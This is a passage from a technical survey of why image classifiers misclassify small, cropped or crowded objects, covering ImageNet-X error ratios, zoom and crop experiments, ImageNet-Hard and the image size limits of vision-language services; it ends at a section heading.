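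They then pasted the targets back at three sizes, in the middle or the top right corner, on either their own background or one from another class. The results below are top-1 accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on the original photographs. The images were 224 by 224 pixels.

| Side of the pasted target (pixels) | Own background, middle | Own background, corner | Other background, middle | Other background, corner |
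|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 84 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| 112 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

The background affected this network much more than the target's position did. At the smallest target size, the network lost 30 points when a centred target was put on a different background, and 6 points when the target was moved to the corner of its own background. At the largest size, the losses were 19 and 2 points.

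Replacing an object's background removes a clue to the right class and adds a clue to a wrong one. Another test by Fatima and colleagues suggests that the added clue causes much of the error. They pasted dogs, which classifiers identify mainly from the animal itself, onto backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as a snorkelling scene. Removing the original backgrounds should have mattered little, yet accuracy was far lower than with randomly chosen backgrounds.

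These results complicate the prediction that zooming in should help with small ancillary objects. Zooming in on a pair of sunglasses removes the surrounding clothes that a model might label instead, but zooming in on a balance beam can crop out the gymnast above it, who is the best clue to what the object is.

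## How often size and crowded scenes accompany errors on ImageNet

To find out how often object size and crowding accompany errors in ordinary photographs, someone has to review a classifier's mistakes and note what is unusual about each picture.

Russakovsky and colleagues did this for GoogLeNet with a random sample of 1,500 test images. They compared it with a person who had practised on 500 other images and could also choose up to five classes per image. By top-5 scoring, GoogLeNet was wrong on 6.8% of the images and the person on 5.1%, or about 102 and 76 images. Only 30 images defeated both. The researchers then sorted the errors by apparent cause:

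| Apparent cause | GoogLeNet errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects from the list | 24 | 12 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a sketch or plush toy | 6 | 0 |
| Confusion of similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator unaware that the class was on the list | – | 18 |
| Annotator had seen too few examples of the class | – | 4 |

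Images containing several objects account for 24% of GoogLeNet's errors and 16% of a human annotator's. Small or thin objects account for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects even when the image contained nothing else from ImageNet's list of classes, so competition between objects can't explain all of these errors.

Russakovsky and colleagues give no separate count for extreme close-ups. They list them among the infrequent causes of error, along with rotated images, heavily hidden objects, collages and images where reading text would help. Roughly 25 GoogLeNet errors remain for all these causes combined after subtracting the categories in the table and about five wrong labels. Close-ups therefore probably caused fewer errors than small objects did.

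These shares depend on the scoring. A classifier allowed five guesses can get a picture of two or three objects right by naming them all, and the pictures in the first row usually showed many more than five classes. Under top-1 scoring, having several objects in a picture would probably cause a larger share of the errors. The sample is also small, at about 100 errors, so the true share for small or thin objects could be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

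More importantly, the study doesn't report how many of the pictures that GoogLeNet got right had small targets. If a fifth of those pictures also did, small targets would be no more common among the errors than among the correct classifications.

### Why classes with small objects are hardly harder

Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated the average share of the picture that one object covers in each class, which ranges from 1.5% for swimming trunks to 85.6% for spider webs. They compared this share with the best accuracy that any contest entry from 2012 to 2014 reached on the class. The correlation was only 0.14, so average size accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

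The correlation was much stronger, at 0.40, when programs also had to draw a box around the object. The surrounding pool can help a program name swimming trunks, but it doesn't show where to draw the box.

A weak correlation between classes can hide a strong effect within each class. Take three classes with invented figures, and split the pictures of each class into a half with smaller objects and a half with larger ones:

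| Class | Average share of the picture | Accuracy, smaller half | Accuracy, larger half | Accuracy, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybug | 10% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Water bottle | 30% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Church | 60% | 80% | 100% | 90% |

In every class, accuracy is 20 points lower when the object is smaller than usual. But the correlation between the second column and the last is only 0.11, because the class averages mostly reflect how hard each kind of object is to recognise. For example, ladybugs have distinctive markings, while water bottles are transparent and varied.

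Accuracy varied even among classes with the same average object size. The best entries reached 97.0% on natural objects and 92.8% on man-made ones, and 94.6% on objects with a little texture and 90.5% on objects with none. Size could also have little effect on accuracy because the best accuracy was already 100% for 121 of the 1,000 classes.

So the correlation of 0.14 is equally compatible with size having no effect and with the large losses that Li and colleagues found when they shrank the same animals. Only comparing pictures within a class can distinguish between the two.

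### Comparing each picture with typical ones of its class

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three *prototypes*, the images of the same class that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators ticked which of sixteen factors made the image different and described the difference in words. For a cow standing in the water at a beach, one annotator ticked six factors, including small size, partial view and background.

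Four of the factors relate to size and crowding. "Smaller" means the object takes up a small part of the scene, and "larger" means it dominates the picture. "Partial view" means the frame cuts the object off, and "multiple objects" means the picture contains at least one other prominent object.

To measure how strongly a factor goes with mistakes, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use the *error ratio*:

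$$\text{error ratio}(f) = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with factor } f}{1-\text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 76% of all pictures right but only 64% of those marked "smaller". The error ratio is 0.36/0.24 = 1.5, so errors are 1.5 times as common on "smaller" pictures as on all pictures. "Smaller" pictures are therefore also 1.5 times as common among the errors as they are overall. This comparison uses the base rate, which is missing from the GoogLeNet study.

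Most pictures differ from their prototypes in several ways, and annotators ticked pose or background for the large majority. The researchers therefore kept one factor per picture for the main analysis, using software to choose the factor closest in meaning to the annotator's written description.

| Factor | Pictures marked | Pictures with this as the main factor | Error ratio of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
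| Smaller | 2,866 | 1,449 | roughly 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Larger | 390 | 151 | roughly 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Partial view | 1,504 | 640 | roughly 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 | 2.03 |

The ranges come from networks trained with different changes to the training images. Small objects and crowded scenes accompany errors more often than close-ups and cut-off objects, as in the GoogLeNet study. The highest ratios are for other factors, such as unusual texture, objects hidden behind something, and unusual subtypes of a class.

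Small size can be an uncommon source of error even when its ratio is 1.5. In the example above, the classifier makes 12,000 errors on the 50,000 pictures. If it gets 36% of the 1,449 pictures whose main factor is "smaller" wrong, that is 522 errors, or about 4% of the total. At its average error rate, it would still have made 348 of these errors.

This is far below GoogLeNet's 21%, but the two figures measure different things. ImageNet-X marks an object as small only if it is small *for its class*. Balance beams are small in most pictures, so they are probably small in the prototypes too, and an ordinary balance beam is not marked. The GoogLeNet study also counted thin objects, and it included only pictures that a classifier got wrong even with five guesses.

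"Multiple objects" is also a narrow category. Annotators marked it for fewer than 4% of the pictures, whereas Volkov and colleagues found objects or labels from more than one class in 33.3%. A desk does not count as a difference if it also appears in the prototypes for "monitor", so a cluttered desk may get no mark.

### How reliable the ratios are

The ratio of 2.03 for multiple objects is based on 41 pictures. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy would have this ratio if it got 20 of them wrong, and chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7. But Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the analysis with every ticked factor, which includes all 1,837 pictures. "Multiple objects" then had the third-highest ratio of the sixteen factors, so the link with errors seems to be real.

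The link between "larger" and errors is less certain. With 151 pictures, a ratio of 1.3 is barely distinguishable from 1. The results also vary widely between groups of classes: four models made no errors on birds whose main factor was "larger", but had ratios between 2.5 and 4.9 on wheeled vehicles. The ambiguity between a car and its wheel may explain some of the errors on vehicles, but the average group has only about nine pictures whose main factor was "larger". Close-ups may also be more common than the count indicates, since "close-up" was one of the twenty words that annotators used most often to summarize a difference.

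Only one trained annotator judged each picture, although several people checked a subset. Random mistakes by annotators would mix up marked and unmarked pictures and push the ratios towards 1, so the true ratios could be somewhat higher.

The choice of prototypes could have the opposite effect. They are the pictures that were easiest for a ResNet-50, so they probably show objects at sizes that suit this network, and any departure from them is likely to look harmful. But they are easy for other networks too, since 115 more accurate models classified them correctly 99.4% of the time on average.

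Youbi Idrissi and colleagues treated the original ImageNet labels as a classifier's answers and scored them against the ReaL labels of Beyer and colleagues. The original labels were least accurate on much the same factors as the models, so some of the extra errors on crowded pictures may be label noise (a later section discusses how much).

### The effect of stronger cropping in training

The ratios come from photographs that differ in many ways at once, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained ResNet-50s with identical settings except for the smallest area a random crop could cover, which ranged from 100% of the photo (no cropping) down to the usual 8%.

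Stronger cropping lowered the error ratio for partial views and raised it for smaller objects. Random crops enlarge objects and often cut them off, so both changes are expected.

The error ratio is relative, though, so a rise doesn't prove that the network became worse at small objects. Suppose cropping reduces the error rate from 30% to 25% overall and from 43.5% to 40% on small objects. The ratio rises from 1.45 to 1.6, although the network now recognises more small objects.

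Cropping also lowered the ratio for unusual patterns and raised it for unusual subtypes, neither of which has much to do with size. In a separate experiment, randomly changing the colours of the training images lowered the ratio for "larger". These spill-over effects, as the researchers call them, make it harder to attribute any single change in a ratio to what the network learned about size.

### Differences between kinds of model

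Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined about 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses in nearly all of them. One of the few differences was that vision transformers handled multiple objects better than ResNets. The researchers suggest this may be because transformers lack average pooling, an explanation that would fit the dilution of small objects described earlier.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) only partly supports this idea. It uses the same annotations to compare a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that does average over its grid. ConvNeXt had the higher error ratio for multiple objects when both were CLIP models, but the ratios were about equal when both had learned from ImageNet labels. If pooling were the main cause, the gap should have appeared in both cases.

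"Smaller" was among the six factors with high error ratios for all four models. The CLIP models generally had lower ratios than the others, but Vishniakov and colleagues warn that the CLIP models' overall accuracy was about 18 points lower. A model with 67.0% accuracy and a ratio of 1.3 for a factor gets 43% of the pictures with that factor wrong, compared with 22% for a model with 85.5% accuracy and a ratio of 1.5.

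In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) examined whether a model does better on a factor than its overall accuracy would predict. They tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 fine-tuned CLIP models and 127 other ImageNet models on the ten factors with enough pictures. "Multiple objects" had too few to be included.

All of the models were less accurate on smaller objects than overall. For their level of accuracy, CLIP models did better than the others on both smaller and larger objects, and worse on partial views. The size results are evidence against the idea that CLIP depends unusually on objects being medium-sized, at least over the range of sizes in ImageNet photos.

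Fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP better at partial views but worse at larger objects. This loss matches Li and colleagues' results with enlarged animals. The agreement matters because ImageNet-X has so few pictures labeled "larger" that neither result would be convincing alone.

### Crowded pictures and the models of 2026

Facebook Research's *Understanding model mistakes with human annotations of ImageNet* provides software for running the ImageNet-X tests on any new model, but the models in these studies are older than the vision-language models of 2026. The best evidence on vision-language models comes from the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, who ranked the objects in 16,666 multi-label pictures by the area of their boxes. The table shows how often, in percent, a model's answer matched the object at each rank. The vision-language models named objects without a list of classes to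 choose from.

| Model | Largest object | Second | Third | Fifth | Any accepted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2 | 26.5 | 16.8 | 7.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.8 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 8.0 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 49.5 | 26.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 75.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 57.3 | 30.8 | 18.7 | 9.0 | 87.2 |
| EVA-02 | 58.8 | 32.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 91.1 |

The columns for smaller objects cover fewer pictures, since not every picture has five boxes. When the label refers to the fifth-largest object, a model predicts it at most 10% of the time, whereas choosing at random among five objects would match it about 20% of the time.

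For every model in the table, between 65% and 67% of acceptable answers name the largest object (the first column divided by the last). GPT-5.4 thus has no stronger tendency to name the largest object than EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4 scores lower mainly because it more often gives an answer that matches none of the objects.

When any accepted label counted as correct, accuracy was only slightly higher on more crowded pictures. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on pictures with two labels and 79.0% on those with six or more, while EVA-02 scored 90.7% and 92.3%. Volkov and colleagues suggest that the extra acceptable answers helped so little because crowded scenes tend to contain many small objects.

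Box area is also an imperfect guide to what stands out. The annotators marked a small but eye-catching hockey puck as dominant, but not a doormat that filled most of its picture. On the 668 multi-label pictures with dominant objects, the models named one of them 71–79% of the time, compared with 50–59% for the largest object in the full set. This is partly because a picture can have several dominant objects, and naming any of them counted. On the 323 pictures where all dominant objects shared one label, the results ranged from 63% for EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, to 82% for Gemma 4.

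## What cropping and zooming tests show

Cropping and zooming tests give better evidence of what caused a particular error than error counts do, since counts show only which features tend to accompany mistakes. The experimenter keeps the model and the photograph the same and changes only which part of the photograph the model receives and at what magnification. If the error goes away, the original framing contributed to it.

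Cropping a photograph to the object can correct a classifier's error or cause one. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives an example of each, in which CLIP chose from a short list of names that included the right one. CLIP classified a whole photograph with an apple in it as "tennis ball", with 89% confidence, and a tight crop of the apple as "apple", with 99%. It classified a car correctly from the whole photograph, but classified a tight crop of the car as "plug".

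A crop enlarges the object, moves it to the middle and removes its surroundings, including competing objects and useful clues. It may also restore lost detail. When cropping corrects an error, the result therefore doesn't show which of these changes was responsible. A later section covers experiments that separate enlargement from the removal of surroundings.

### 324 framings of every photograph

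Taesiri and colleagues tried 324 framings of each photograph. Their software resizes the photograph so that its shorter side has one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. It then divides the result into a 3 × 3 grid and cuts out a 224 × 224 pixel square around the centre of each cell, filling any missing area with blank pixels. For a square photograph, each crop covers about 5% of the image at the largest scale, and the whole image is only 10 pixels wide at the smallest.

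They counted a picture as solved if at least one of its framings produced the right label:

$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{k\le N}\,[\hat y(T_k x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $M$ is the number of pictures, $T_k x_i$ is picture $i$ in framing $k$, and the bracket has the same meaning as in the formula for top-1 accuracy. The table gives the results, in percent, on ImageNet's validation images.

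| Model | Standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 85.19 | 90.03 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 92.30 | 95.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45 | 92.08 | 95.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 94.46 | 96.78 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 95.05 | 97.19 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 94.19 | 96.78 |
| Random guessing | 0.10 | 3.60 | 32.40 |

For 87% of the images that ResNet-50 misclassified with the standard crop, at least one other framing led to a correct classification. When Taesiri and colleagues also accepted the ReaL labels, the best result was 98.91%, for ViT-B/32.

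Zooming in helped with far more pictures than zooming out. ResNet-50 classified 7.59% of the pictures correctly only in enlarged framings and 0.40% only in shrunken ones. The comparison is uneven because 234 of the 324 framings enlarge the photograph and only 81 shrink it below 224 pixels. Zooming out also can't show anything the photographer left out, though it can restore edges that the standard crop removes. In one drawing, for example, only the zoomed-out version shows the animal's whole body.

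None of the five ImageNet-trained networks gave an accepted label for 0.39% of the pictures, just under 200, in any framing. Taesiri and colleagues sort these pictures into four groups. Some are too dark, blurred or obstructed to contain enough information. Others show the object in a rare form. A third group contains illusions, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase. The last group shows objects from several classes, not all of which are among the accepted labels, so the networks' answers may have been right.

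### Why the best of many tries overstates the gain

Best-of-324 accuracy is an upper bound, because choosing the right answer from the 324 requires already knowing the label. It also doesn't measure how often a framing leads to a wrong answer, since a picture counts as solved even if only one framing gives the right answer and the other 323 give wrong ones.

Allowing 324 attempts per picture raises the score of even random guessing. Someone who named 324 different classes at random out of 1,000 would score the 32.4% shown in the table. (With repeated answers allowed, the score would be about 28%.) ResNet-50's 96.78% is far above either figure, but a trained network's wrong answers are much better than random guesses. They usually come from a small group of plausible classes that often includes the label. If each framing of a misclassified picture had only a 1% chance of producing the label,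 and the framings were independent, at least one of the 324 would succeed for 96% of such pictures. Neighbouring framings look alike, so they aren't independent, but the example shows that the combined score can be high even when each framing has a small chance of success.

A better comparison is to allow the network several answers without changing the framing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location* (Karianakis, Dong and Soatto, 2015) reports that AlexNet's five highest-scoring classes included the label for about 80% of whole ImageNet pictures. That closes roughly 70% of the gap between AlexNet's single-answer accuracy and its best-of-324 accuracy.

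Taesiri and colleagues point out that 36 framings do nearly as well as 324, while 36 random guesses would solve only 3.6% of the pictures. This is a fair reply to the worry about pure guessing, but they used the labels to choose the 36, repeatedly adding whichever framing solved the most remaining pictures. The random baseline also has the same weakness as before.

In a test run for another purpose, researchers masked the labelled objects in ImageNet pictures, using the annotated boxes, and searched for the best framing of what was left. At least one framing still produced the right label for 45.23% of the pictures. When so many framings are tried, a right answer doesn't even show that the labelled object was in view.

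They also raise the possibility that ten years of progress in image classification consisted largely of learning where to look, since AlexNet, from 2012, reaches 90% with the right framing. But better features must account for a good part of the progress. The table shows that even with the best framing, AlexNet fails on about three times as many pictures as ResNet-50. The gap is wider on ImageNet-A, where the best-of-324 scores are 42.23% for AlexNet and 98.45% for CLIP.

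### Zooming without the label

A usable method has to choose or combine framings without knowing the correct label. When Taesiri and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's class probabilities over the enlarged framings, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.75% to 77.30%, a gain of 1.6 points compared with the upper bound of 21. Taking the most confident answer from any framing lowered accuracy to 73.24%. The older practice of averaging ten ordinary crops gave 77.43%, so zooming gave this network no advantage over ordinary averaging. ViT-B/32 did benefit from zooming, reaching 79.31% with the enlarged framings compared with 77.87% with the ten crops.

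They also built zooming into MEMO, an existing method that adjusts a network to each test picture. MEMO makes 16 altered versions of the picture and averages the network's probabilities over them. It then changes the network's weights slightly to make that average more decisive, which means lowering its entropy

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$. Finally, the adjusted network classifies the original picture. The usual version of MEMO distorts the picture in many ways, including rotations and colour changes. Taesiri and colleagues replaced all of these with the random resized crop.

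A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.13% without MEMO to 77.27% when MEMO used the usual distortions and 77.50% when it used only crops. Across three networks and five test sets, crops gave accuracy an average of 0.28 points higher than the usual distortions and ran about 1.6 times as fast. In one picture, the network first relied on a kitchen appliance and missed the pug, but after the adjustment it relied on the dog. The small gains suggest that most of the difficulty is in finding the right framing without the label.

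### Zooming to the centre, and CLIP's losses

One framing needs no search at all, which is to enlarge the picture and keep the middle. On ImageNet-A this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (Another table in the same paper has 0.21% as the starting point.)

ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to the picture or the network would raise the score a little. ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which were not used to select the images, score 1.37% and 2.69% with the standard crop, so this effect perhaps accounts for two points of the gain, and most of the gain must have another source.

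Some of the error comes from where objects are in the picture. For each of nine zoom positions, Taesiri and colleagues calculated the percentage of pictures that could be classified correctly at one or more scales. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but by only 1 to 5 points on the other test sets. A network can therefore improve on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by learning to focus on the centre, although researchers built both sets to test recognition of difficult objects.

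Zooming to the centre helped every ImageNet-trained network on both datasets, but not CLIP, whose accuracy fell steadily as the scale moved away from the standard one in either direction. On ObjectNet, averaging over the enlarged views lowered CLIP's accuracy by 8.2 points.

Taesiri and colleagues offer two explanations for why applying the same zoom to every picture hurts CLIP. CLIP may already pick out the relevant region, so that zooming only removes information, or it may need some background and do badly with a lone object in a tight crop. They leave open whether its image encoder or its text encoder would be responsible. CLIP can still benefit from a closer view. At least one framing led to the correct answer for 98.45% of the ImageNet-A pictures, and keeping CLIP's most confident answer from the enlarged framings raised its accuracy there from 71.28% to 76.57%.

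### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues also used zooming to select difficult pictures. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on all 324 framings of pictures from ImageNet and several related test sets, including artificially corrupted ones, and kept the pictures for which no framing gave an accepted label. After cleaning, 10,980 pictures remained. They named the collection ImageNet-Hard because zooming alone isn't enough for a model, or at least for CLIP, to classify the pictures correctly.

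The scores below are for the standard framing of each model.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 1.86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 2.02 |
| AlexNet | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 15.93 |
| ViT-B/32 | 18.52 |
| EfficientNet-B7, 600 pixels | 23.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 800 pixels | 39.00 |

CLIP comes last, below AlexNet, because the collection is made up of images it misclassified. The same selection effect gives ResNet-50 its near-zero score on ImageNet-A. The 336-pixel version of CLIP was not used to select the images but scores almost as low, so the two versions must get most of the same images wrong.

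Models with larger inputs tended to do better, but extra pixels alone did not help. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the pictures with an image generator and then shrank them to each model's input size, accuracy fell slightly.

EfficientNet-L2's 39.00% was still the highest score in the Taesiri and colleagues table on Hugging Face in mid-2024. All of the models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so it doesn't show what the vision-language models of 2026 can do. Wrong labels also put a perfect score out of reach. Choosing pictures that models misclassify under every crop concentrates these errors, since no crop will lead a model to predict a label that doesn't fit the picture. The researchers removed 2,280 of 13,630 pictures after human checks, and they estimate that 14.7% of the final labels are still wrong or doubtful.

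### Cropping to the object's true box

A test with an annotated box avoids the problem of many tries because it uses one framing per picture, fixed before the model answers. The box still comes from someone who knows the label, so the result shows how much perfect knowledge of the object's location would help.

Karianakis and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet's validation images in 2015. The table gives top-5 error in percent, so lower is better.

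| What the network receives | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.96 | 13.24 |
| Tight box around the target | 20.41 | 12.44 |
| Box with a margin of 10 pixels | 17.65 | 10.30 |
| Box with a 25% margin | 15.08 | 8.37 |
| Average over 8 margins from 0 to 70 pixels | 14.22 | 7.84 |

AlexNet did slightly worse on tight boxes than on whole pictures, even though the boxes marked the object's exact location. Adding a margin of 10 pixels reversed the result. The best single margin was 25%, on a scale where 0% is the tight box and 100% is the whole picture, and accuracy fell with larger margins. Karianakis and colleagues conclude that the immediate neighbourhood of an object helps these networks, while the rest of the picture is mostly clutter. The benefit may not come only from clues in the background, because a margin also shows the object's outline against its surroundings and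 makes the crop more like the training pictures.

The last row does better than any single margin, which again shows the value of averaging. Another version works without the true box. It generates 80 candidate boxes, keeps the 12 with the most decisive predictions, and averages these with ordinary crops. This lowered VGG16's error to 8.02%, compared with 8.85% from averaging 150 ordinary crops, so choosing better regions contributed less than a percentage point.

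The boxes made a much larger difference on ObjectNet. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Ali Borji drew boxes by hand in all 18,574 pictures from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then tested six networks on both the boxed areas and the whole scenes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxed areas. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

Borji also reports a gain of only 10 to 15 points, from comparing his box results with Barbu and colleagues' published whole-scene results. Their code was not available, and his own whole-scene scores were lower than theirs, perhaps because they prepared the pictures differently. The larger figure is fairer because it compares two framings under the same code. Even adding 30 points to the published scores would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet, so poor framing explains much of ObjectNet's difficulty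 but not all of it.

An ordinary centre crop can give most of the gain that comes from cropping to a box. Janouskova and colleagues tested a small ConvNeXt on ObjectNet and scored it with multiple accepted labels. It reached 25.70% on whole pictures, 37.53% on centre crops and 39.25% on boxes found by a detector. The centre crop helps this much because ObjectNet's pictures are tall phone photographs with the object near the middle, so it mainly cuts off the ends.

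On ImageNet-A, however, the same centre crop raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by only 3.4 points, while the detected boxes raised it by 19.6. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021; not the *ImageNet-E* team) had ten volunteers draw boxes around the targets by hand. The researchers dropped 127 pictures, mainly ones that contained objects from other classes or that the volunteers couldn't recognise. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent.

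| Model | Whole picture | Hand-drawn box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81 | 29.42 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

ResNet-50 starts at zero accuracy because the test images were chosen from those it got wrong. ResNeXt-50 starts above zero and gains almost as much, so this selection effect can't explain the results. ResNeXt-50 misclassified 94 of 100 sampled pictures, and in about 70% of those errors, the area that most supported its wrong answer did not overlap the target.

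Most of the errors remain after cropping. Li and colleagues made a further set of 3,286 pictures, using only objects that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping. In each picture, the target fills about as much of the frame as is usual for its class. The best network scored 49.57% on this set, while two trained people, tested on 600 of the pictures, scored 79.5% and 76.7%. The errors that remain with good framing have more to do with how the objects look, such as odd poses and partly hidden bodies.

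### Boxes found by software

In practice, nobody supplies the true box, so a program has to find it. Li and colleagues used a detector to propose 20 regions per picture, classified each with EfficientNet-B7, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 45.74%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the one from hand-drawn boxes.

Janouskova and colleagues use a newer detector, OWLv2, which gives every region a score $w$ for how much it looks like an object of any kind. The classifier's confidence in its answer for a region is $p$. Their method picks the region $k$ with the highest product $w_k p_k$ and prefers its answer to that for the whole picture only if

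$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_{\text{whole}}$$

where $w_1$ is the highest object score in the picture. The table shows accuracy in percent for the region alone, the whole picture alone, and the combination. Hard ImageNet is the set of 15 context-dependent classes from Moayeri and colleagues, and has nothing to do with ImageNet-Hard.

| Model and test set | Whole picture | Region | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
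| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.35 | 82.23 | 83.38 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.36 | 29.99 | 25.64 |
| ConvNeXt, Hard ImageNet | 81.33 | 76.40 | 81.33 |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet | 82.12 | 77.15 | 82.41 |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet-A | 60.93 | 64.63 | 65.87 |
| SigLIP 2, Hard ImageNet | 74.40 | 57.33 | 73.07 |

When SigLIP 2 receives only the detected region, its accuracy falls by 5 points on ImageNet, much like that of the related model CLIP, and by 17 points on Hard ImageNet. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the larger loss mainly to the detector choosing the wrong object. When they used the true label to guide the detector, adding the region improved accuracy on Hard ImageNet instead of lowering it. Missing context could also contribute to the loss, since a crop around a balance beam removes the gymnast.

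In the first row, cropping lowers ConvNeXt's accuracy by only 0.12 points because the answers it corrects nearly balance the ones it makes wrong. The combined answer is always either the whole-picture answer or the region answer, so its 1.03-point gain over the whole picture means that the region gives the right answer and the whole picture a wrong one for at least 1.03% of the photographs. Since the region scores 0.12 points lower overall, cropping must also turn right answers into wrong ones for at least 1.15%.

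### What a rescue by cropping proves

Suppose a model misclassifies a photograph but gives the right answer when the image is cropped to a box around the target plus a fixed margin. If the model bases that answer on the target itself, it has learned the class well enough to identify this particular object, and the photograph contains enough information to do so. The object's pose or unusual appearance can't have been enough on its own to cause the error.

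If a model classifies an image correctly only after cropping, that does not show whether the original mistake was a recognition error or a selection error. Cropping a picture of an ant on a flower both enlarges the ant and removes the flower, so it should help in either case.

If cropping an image leads the model to the labeled answer, that doesn't show that its first answer was false. In the photograph with the window screen and the plant pot, a crop around either object might well produce that object's name, and the experimenter crops to the screen only because it is the labeled object.

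A crop may also correct a single error by chance. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting an image by one pixel can change a model's prediction, so a model that scores two classes almost equally may switch to the right one after any disturbance to the image. Repeating the test with several slightly different crop boxes would reveal this, as would a control crop of the same size from elsewhere in the picture. If the control produces the right label about as often, showing the target was not what corrected the error.

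A model may still misclassify a cropped image even if it can recognise the object, because the crop may have removed a clue the model needs or framed the object more tightly than in the model's training images. Cropping made AlexNet's results slightly worse without a margin but clearly better with a 10-pixel margin, so an experimenter should at least try a wider box before calling the mistake a recognition error.

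## How small an object current vision-language models can recognise

A crop can restore detail only if the model lacked it, so it matters how much of a photograph's detail reaches the model. In most of the experiments so far, the researchers resized the pictures themselves and knew their final size. People who use a commercial vision-language model usually send the picture to an online service, which may shrink a large photograph before the model receives it, or reject it.

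### What the services do to a large photograph

According to Anthropic's *Vision*, each visual token in Claude covers 28 by 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, and the service shrinks larger images to meet both limits. The limits for earlier models are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. No side of the original image may exceed 8,000 pixels. Developers can choose to receive an error instead of having the image shrunk.

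OpenAI divides images into tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, which it calls patches. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives the photo at full size, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks images to 2,500 patches or fewer.

Google limits the number of tokens per image but doesn't state a pixel size. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models turn an image into roughly 280, 560, 1,120 (the default) or 2,240 tokens, depending on the setting. In *Know When to Zoom* (November 2026), Siddharth Vohra and Min Xu estimated the pixel size from what Gemini 3.8 Flash could read. At the default setting, it performed as if the service had shrunk large images to a long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels.

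Take an object 100 pixels wide in a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, where it fills 0.08% of the picture:

| Service and setting | Image the model receives | Apparent size (pixels wide) | Tokens per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 100 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | 46 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 55 | 2.0 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,270 × 952 | 32 | 1.1 |
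| Gemini, default | about 2,300 wide | about 58 | about 1 |
| Standard ImageNet preparation, 16-pixel tokens | 224 × 224 | 9 | 0.5 |

All of the services preserve far more of this object than the standard ImageNet preparation does. Objects lose more detail in larger photos. In a drone photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, a car 20 pixels wide is shrunk to about 6 pixels before it reaches Claude, a fifth of the width of a token. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo because it would need 47,000 patches.

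A photo of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in ImageNet, is within all these limits, so the services don't shrink it. Shrinking therefore can't explain the mistakes that GPT-5.4 and similar models make on such photos.

### Reading printed codes

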